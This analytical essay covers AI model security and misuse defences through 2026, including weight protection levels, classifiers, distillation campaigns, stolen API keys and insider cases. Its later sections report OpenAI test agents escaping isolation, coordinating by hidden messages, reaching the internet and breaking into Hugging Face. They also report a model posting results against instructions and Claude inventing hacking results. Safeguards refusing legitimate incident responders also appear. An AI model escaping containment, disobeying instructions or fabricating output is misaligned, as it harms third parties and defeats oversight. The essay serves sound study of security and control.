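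Some people think developers need SL5 soon and are not working towards it fast enough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development and a massive investment. Companies have reason to spend too little, because they bear the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to the public. The post therefore argues for a partnership with government, while acknowledging that government involvement also has risks.

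The strongest part of this case is that developers must start some security work years before a model needs it. Frameworks like Anthropic's require more security once tests show that a model has become more dangerous. This can work for SL3, if RAND is right that a developer can get there in six to twelve months, but not for a level that takes five years. If a model that needs SL5 arrived in 2028, the work would have had to start in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* also predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, although developers could make some other improvements quickly.

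Some preparatory work is under way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for shielded enclosures, equipment that might leak signals, and rooms that hold secret intelligence. In 2024, RAND suggested building a sealed hardware device that runs a model without releasing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a similar idea, but still as something that "could provide" protection.

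Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as a recommendation for the industry. That recommendation applies to models that could help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing create new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

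Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for models of the second kind. Version 3.0 instead commits Anthropic to ambitious research projects on security and to keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work. A public roadmap sets out further goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress on these but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its protection while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It has also made some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

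This argument is stronger when developers' models are similarly capable. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 67%. If one company makes itself perfectly secure, that chance falls only to 59%, which supports Anthropic's argument. But if that company's model is well ahead of the others, the best model's chance of being stolen falls from 20% to zero. The argument is therefore weaker for a company at the frontier than for one in the middle of the field.

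The argument also fits pausing better than it fits security. A developer that pauses gives up its competitive position, while one that locks up its weights gives up money and some speed but keeps its most valuable property away from competitors. The critics' point about incentives still applies, because missing a public goal has milder consequences than breaking a hard commitment, and a company under pressure will probably take that into account.

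Anthropic's recommendations stop at about SL4, which is also odd. Anthropic says that even users backed by top-tier states should gain nothing from stealing a model that can greatly speed up research. By RAND's definition, SL4 stops only the standard operations of such states, and stealing a model like that would surely be a top priority for them. But Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible international safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states had joined one.

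### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders have begun to grade developers' published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them against fixed criteria. One criterion is whether a policy pairs each danger threshold with a measurable containment threshold, meaning how well the developer must guard the model. Anthropic scored 10% on this criterion. The evaluators found only a vague figure for the resources that containment needs, presumably Anthropic's expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or related tasks. Because that figure describes effort, a company could meet it and still have weak security.

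The score applies to a policy Anthropic has since replaced, but version 3.0 would probably do no better on this criterion. Version 3.0 calls for developers to make a strong argument that their protection is good enough, and sets fewer requirements in advance.

Scores of this kind also measure documents, and it is much harder to find out how secure the developers actually are. The forum post puts most of them at SL2 to SL3, but this is an outside estimate made without an audit. The *International AI Safety Report* gives no levels, but says that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

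Developers could set the kind of measurable threshold the evaluators want, but testing it would be expensive. Suppose a developer promised that a team of ten with $1 million and six months would succeed in stealing the weights less than one time in ten. Ten failed attempts in a row would not show this, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). The developer would need 29 failures in a row, at a cost of up to $29 million, and its systems would have changed long before the last team finished. Testing single steps is cheaper and quicker. For example, a tester could ask 50 engineers to approve a colleague's suspicious request for access to the weights and count how many agree.

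## 2023 to 2026: stopping misuse and copying through ordinary access

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can use a cheap, ordinary account instead of stealing the weights, and the developer's own computers will run the model. Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval don't prevent this, because customers must be able to send requests and read the answers. But a developer that hosts its model can see what a hostile user asks for and close the account the same day, which Meta couldn't do after the LLaMA leak.

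### From refusals to bans

The oldest defence is training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model decides from the conversation alone, so it has to take what users say about themselves largely on trust.

A classifier is a separate model that scores requests, answers or both for signs of a particular harm, such as work on a biological weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or raises an alarm. The developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, which helps when a new kind of misuse appears.

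Account investigators look at a longer period and often at several accounts together. They check when an account is active, how it pays, which other accounts resemble it and what purpose its requests serve together. When they find abuse, they ban the accounts, warn victims and sometimes inform the authorities. They may also publish a threat report so that other developers can look for the same people. Verified access, by contrast, gives a less restrictive model to people who have shown who they are and what they do.

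| Layer | What it judges | Where the skills usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | One conversation | Safety research |
| Classifier | One request or answer | Safety research, with experts on each kind of harm |
| Account investigation | Weeks of activity, often across accounts | Fraud and intelligence work |
| Ban | An account or group of accounts | Fraud work |
| Threat report | A whole campaign | Intelligence work |
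| Verified access | A person or organisation | Fraud work (identity checks) and security |

A company can still put all of this in one department. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse, sits inside its Safeguards organisation, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). This makes sense because investigators and the people who build classifiers need information from each other. A classifier's alarm can give investigators their first lead, and what they learn about an attacker gives the classifier's builders new training examples.

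Unlike accidental faults, attackers also react to repairs, so protecting one model can send them to another. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarises a case in which, according to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protection.

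### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are so rare that even a good classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | about 100,000 |
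| Missed or correctly passed | 50 | about 99.9 million |

Only 950 of roughly 101,000 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. If the system blocks everything it flags, it blocks about 100,000 harmless requests a day. If people first spend three minutes checking each alarm, the company needs about 630 reviewers working eight hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of its current rate.

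A slower second check can do part of this work. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 855 real cases and about 1,000 false ones remain, which a dozen people could review. But the system then misses 145 malicious requests instead of 50. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but a virologist's question about how a virus spreads may well trigger false alarms in both.

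Counting alarms per account also helps. Suppose the 100 million requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and the malicious requests come from 100 accounts that send ten each. If false alarms fall at random, only about 150 innocent accounts will have three or more in a day, while nearly all of the 100 malicious accounts will. Investigators then have about 250 accounts to review, 40% of which are malicious.

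In practice, false alarms cluster among people whose normal work resembles an attack. If another 1,000 accounts belong to malware analysts, virologists and others who set off the classifier several times a day, the share of hostile accounts drops from 40% to 8%. These professionals would also lose the most from a ban.

### What the developer keeps and who reads it

Investigators can count alarms over time, or work out how a campaign began, only if the developer has kept records. In the invented service, thirty days of records would contain three billion requests, 30,000 of them malicious. For each malicious request, the developer would also be storing about 100,000 others, including people's medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work.

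The developer could keep only the flagged exchanges, which would reduce the number stored to about three million. But then an investigator who identifies a hostile account on day 20 couldn't see any of its unflagged activity from the first 19 days. A law firm, however, may want its provider to keep nothing. The developer has to decide how long to keep each kind of record, who may open one, and for what reason. Stricter rules will protect customers better but make investigations harder.

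The records can also contain the words of people who never signed up. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and collected the answers as training data. According to unwire.hk, working login details for a body linked to Russia's defence ministry leaked this way. Anyone at Anthropic who investigated the traffic would have had to look at conversations customers thought they were having with another company.

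Reviewers can read the full text of a request and still not know what it is for. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a grant application that someone asked Claude to help write. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could support better vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute, which was one reason for Anthropic's concern. The company reported five biological cases of this general kind, all involving working scientists. It said it could not conclude that the scientists meant harm, and a higher classifier score would not have settled the question.

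### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

The operators misled the model about who they were and what the work was for. Each task looked like legitimate technical work, so checking requests one at a time revealed little. Anthropic eventually detected the attack from its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second. Over the next ten days it mapped the attack, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the targets.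 Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of what to steal. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

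Anthropic can see what its own model did, so its description of the requests deserves more trust than its description of the people behind them. The report gives readers almost no way to check its account. It doesn't include the evidence linking those people to the Chinese state. It also doesn't name the victims, which may protect them, or list technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs.

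Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a much wider range of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. The company says the cases "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common misuse is or what share of it Anthropic catches.

Some cases show that banning a user can achieve little once they have what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic judged that the account was linked to the country's state security agency. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the account had no effect on it. In another case, operators in Yemen used Claude for guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked only some of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

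Outsiders can check reports of influence campaigns more easily, because the campaigns publish their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work. Because OpenAI named the institute, anyone can compare the website's articles with the originals. OpenAI's claim that Russians ran the accounts still depends on data that only the company has.

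### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it also works through ordinary access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts and against its terms of service. It argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but developers would have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their products even if the copies were safe.

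In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
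| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that the traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If about 3,500 accounts were active on that day, they averaged about 850 exchanges each, which an investigator would notice quickly. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

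The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September would have been harder to spot by checking accounts one at a time, so OpenAI had to recognise what thousands of them had in common. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators were after the model's protected reasoning, an internal record of how it works through a task, which users don't normally see. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is unlikely to make any one account look strange. It then found a related group of 15,000 users and says it had fully stopped the operation by 28 July.

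The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and closed the weakness. OpenAI did not say how often the attempts succeeded. It blamed associates of Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity but gave no figure for how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

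### What outsiders have confirmed

Independent researchers confirmed the weakness by recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. The tests stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. The tests don't show who ran the campaign. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to say more "for security reasons". Moonshot AI had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

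The strongest outside support for the general accusation comes from the US government. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

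The agencies can draw on intelligence that developers don't have, so their agreement adds some support to the developers' accusation. But they may have relied on the developers' own records, which would make the two accusations less independent than they look. Some details in the advisory are also wrong or badly worded. It says that DeepSeek copied several other companies' models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The models it lists as copied include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

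Companies outside China also use distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. It seems well established that companies train on their competitors' outputs, but it is much less clear how large each campaign was or how much the copied answers contributed to any particular model.

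### The trouble with answering suspects badly

The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run around the clock, or new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. These patterns will also flag some legitimate businesses, such as one that runs an automated service all night. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers can also quietly move suspected operators to a weaker model.

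Base rates also matter when a developer secretly degrades the answers of suspected distillers. Suppose 1,000 of a million customers are distilling the model and the developer detects them with the same accuracy as in the earlier example. It would degrade the answers of 950 distillers and 999 innocent customers. If it banned the innocent customers instead, they would complain, and it would learn that its detector was wrong. Customers who secretly get worse answers have nothing specific to complain about, so they may make mistakes by relying on those answers while the developer never learns of its error.

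Secrecy is useful because a distiller who knows about the switch to a weaker model will open another account. A reasonable compromise would be to degrade answers secretly only after a person has reviewed the case, and to recheck a random sample of these cases later. The agencies reserve some changes for confirmed cases, but their advice on weaker models also applies to suspected ones.

### Using somebody else's account

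All the account-based layers depend on the customer being the one using the account. Google's threat intelligence group and its security company Mandiant have described a growing trade in stolen access to AI services, known as LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026, with bills of up to $1 million. In one, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, at roughly $2 each.

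Some groups specialise in breaking in, and others collect and resell the stolen access. One resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. Google thinks the service could only profit at that price by using stolen keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model.

Someone who steals an API key inherits the victim's good record, and banning the account cuts off the victim too. A resold key may also carry requests from many strangers at once, which makes it hard to work out what any one of them is doing. An unexpected increase in the bill may therefore be the most useful warning. A spending limit would cap the loss even if the developer couldn't identify the attacker and its classifiers detected nothing.

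These findings are easier to believe than most of the developers' reports because Mandiant worked on the victims' own systems. Google has a commercial interest, since it sells both AI services and security advice, but the findings also broadly fit Anthropic's September report, which describes a Russian-speaking hacker using stolen keys.

A break-in at OpenCode, whose software helps people write programs with AI, shows how keys to AI models can leak. On 17 October 2026 the company confirmed that intruders had entered an old system the night before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the system was about to be shut down and may have exposed customers' keys for all three developers' models. The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's online service, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000.

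OpenCode linked the theft to "a large-scale distillation attack" without explaining how. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*, objected to calling the theft of keys "distillation". He has a point, because the label affects who investigates and what they look for. A company collecting training data leaves different traces from a criminal reselling cheap access, and the public evidence doesn't show which was behind the OpenCode theft.

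### When the model refuses the defender

The same layers can also block people responding to an attack. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents, which turned out to come from an OpenAI test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. This required submitting large amounts of the attackers' commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

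The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. The team estimated that this let it finish in hours what would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that a team responding to an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine hostile code or its account flagged. His business is built on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument. But the company's disclosure says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, which makes the rest of its account more believable.

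OpenCode had similar trouble three months later. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, citing TechCrunch, reports that co-founder Dax Raad said attackers kept trying to get into the company's systems for 48 hours, and that the models helping with the defence began refusing to analyse malicious code. Some malware analysts complain as well. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports that Anthropic's Opus models seem to be getting more restrictive about analysing hostile programs. In an informal comparison it describes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faster than the open model Kimi K3 but missed a technical clue that K3 found. One task is weak evidence about either model in general, and these are all individual accounts, so they don't show how often refusals hinder defenders.

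Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. A developer's own staff can evidently get help from its models with such work even when an outside team might not.

Part of the explanation is that wrongly refusing a defender annoys a customer, while missing an attacker can get the developer's product taken off the market. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. David Sacks, the government's former AI adviser, instead concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

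In late July, Nvidia and others made a broader case for open models, arguing that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that where attack is much easier than defence, open access can help attackers at least as much as defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a model is too risky. Both arguments can be right about different models. Hugging Face added no danger by using GLM-5.2, which was already public, but that doesn't show that the next, more capable model should be public too.

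### Letting known defenders through

The log of an attack contains the same commands whether the attacker or the victim submits it, so the developer needs information about the person submitting it. Verified access programmes are meant to provide this. During the October attack, OpenCode gained access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, whose models are less likely to refuse verified users' requests for defensive work. Raad said this improved his team's ability to investigate, though this is only one customer's impression.

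Such a programme also makes the remaining alarms more useful. In the example of the million accounts, the 1,000 professionals who set off the classifier every day reduced the hostile share of flagged accounts from 40% to 8%. If the developer verifies them and reviews their accounts separately, the hostile share of the main list returns to 40%.

OpenCode got its access when the attack was already under way. A team that has to prove its identity during a break-in responds more slowly, so verification helps most if it happens in advance. OpenAI's *Security* page lists an expansion of Daybreak on 10 August 2026 and an offering for "frontline defenders" on 3 September. Large companies with security departments will probably enrol early, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not think of it until something goes wrong, and may have no employer to vouch for them. Hugging Face advises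 teams to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident, which also keeps the logs private but requires expensive hardware.

Verifying users' identities doesn't establish their intent either. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases had real jobs, and in the chikungunya case the institution was part of what worried the company. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. If a programme has 5,000 members and thieves steal 1% of their keys each year, they gain access to 50 accounts with weaker safeguards. The developer would have to keep monitoring verified accounts for misuse, even though the classifier flags their members' normal work as misuse.

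## 2026: break-ins, insiders and security as a condition for training

Five cases in 2026 tested how well AI developers protected their code, plans and internal conversations. No public account of these cases describes stolen model weights. In one case, the intruders were a developer's own models.

In the first case, decided on 29 January, a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a review for the law firm BakerHostetler, reports that Ding moved more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, servers and networks that Google uses to train and run large models. While still at Google, Ding secretly became involved with technology companies in China.

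Ding used his own login. His 1,000 files, spread over a year, come to about three a day, and the transfers were tiny compared with a set of model weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. According to prosecutors, Google noticed unusual activity and told the authorities. It did the same in a second insider case, *United States v. Ghandali*, in which the Justice Department has announced an indictment. The department acknowledged Google's referrals in both cases and encourages other companies to report such cases. OpenAI had not told the FBI about its 2023 intrusion.

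In July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Hacktron's account in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They also reached internal systems, including the shared repository that holds most of the company's code. The repository is so large and tangled that it may once have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Hacktron shared its findings with OpenAI, which thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

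### The agents that broke out of a test

The intrusion into Hugging Face, also in July, began as an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use because it wanted to measure what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents left each other messages in a shared internal service, got online, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

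They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

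| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff close a known weakness, and testing later resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its servers |
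| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual use of credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first message to the alert that led to a full investigation. The people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. They repaired the service and carried on, much as the Saudi refinery did after its first unexplained shutdown. A safety manager would call the May observations a near miss that nobody escalated.

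OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour.

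The test itself also made the agents more likely to break in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A human tester stuck for days would probably ask whether the task was broken, and OpenAI is now training its models to do the same or to stop.

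A hypothetical example shows why the message board mattered. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers. If they work separately, the chance that at least one gets past both is about 9.5%. If the first agent past the first barrier tells the others how it got through, they can all try the second, and the chance rises to over 99.9%. Some agents read the board and declined to take part, but that offered little protection while others carried on.

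Separating safety from security by intent doesn't work well in this case. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. But the agents searched for weak points and combined them, as an informed attacker would, so the odds that engineers calculate for random faults did not apply. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links to tests by the security firm Irregular.

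### A recorder and a chat system

On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a conference room that executives used. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the names of those most likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also, according to the filing, in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charges are unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

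OpenAI had found the recorder itself, but how it did so is not public. The company counts the case as a sign that its security programme works. The discovery supports that view, but it gives little indication of how long a recorder could have run unnoticed. If the charges are true, Alfozan was after secrets spoken aloud, which limits on outgoing data can't protect.

Later in October the start-up Cathedral Systems announced that it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contacts for customers and partners, and basic user account records. The two statements are compatible, but neither shows how much Cathedral read about the models. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 had also gone through employees' messages, so developers had known about this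 route for three years.

On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's own defences. OpenAI also plans to pay outsiders who report critical weaknesses up to four times as much, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

Hacktron and Cathedral both announced their break-ins, but a spy who got equally far would have kept quiet, so public cases don't reliably indicate how many intrusions there are. They do show that small outside teams could get into two of the leading developers within four months.

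### The same controls for thieves and models

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon provided a safer, more limited way to run code, then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

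Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, partly because of the break-in and partly because of its upcoming model Astra. On 7 August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the existing framework, a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Axios reported that OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

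The new requirements cover isolation, monitoring and access. Jobs that run code written by a model must be more strongly isolated, and compromising one job should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI must monitor models of a certain capability when they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, and must monitor Astra whenever it uses tools. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July incident and promised tighter control over access to weights in general. It has published much less detail about these controls on weights than about isolation.

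Most of these measures work against several kinds of attacker at once:

| Measure | Thief from outside | Dishonest employee | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Harder to get in or send weights out | Harder to send files out | Harder to reach other companies |
| Narrow access rights | A stolen account opens less | Sees less outside the job | Finds fewer ways to spread |
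| Monitoring | Shows unusual logins | Shows unusual downloads | Shows unusual actions and reasoning |
| Power to stop a job | Ends a hijacked run | Ends an unauthorised run | Ends the model's output |
| Alignment training | No direct effect | No direct effect | Makes attacks less likely |

The last row shows the main difference, which is that a developer can train its own model to stay within its task but can't train an outside attacker. In a later test, OpenAI found that using the setup and instructions of the customer version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, though this was OpenAI's own test of one kind of task. A developer also has to run some tests without those protections to learn what the model could do for an attacker, and during those tests it has to rely more on isolation to contain the model.

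Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitor caught it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

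OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and find weaknesses before the next run. Among other things, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. But a model that can find such weaknesses is also capable enough to be dangerous when the barriers are meant to contain it, and the next model will probably be better at finding and exploiting them.

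OpenAI also has to loosen a new model's isolation when employees start using it for their work. The model may then get access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, built-in protections and live monitoring. In one example of the risk, an earlier internal model got onto the internet and publicly posted its test results despite instructions to keep them private, according to Transformer. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. The company disclosed the incident to the public at least ten weeks after it happened.

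### Who can stop a run

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that every job has its own identifier and that the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Control Room denies the request if someone has stopped the job. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop the job, rather than immediately, because the software stores each permission for a short time.

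The 35 seconds are only the last part of the wait. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign, which is a long time for agents that work much faster than people.

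OpenAI has begun to take people out of the most urgent decisions. The monitor can now trigger a stop through Control Room on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

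| Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|
| The monitor, automatically | Signs of trouble, such as contact with the internet |
| Safety, security and research staff | A serious alert they can't show to be false within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's leadership | Advice from an internal safety group, which leadership may reject |

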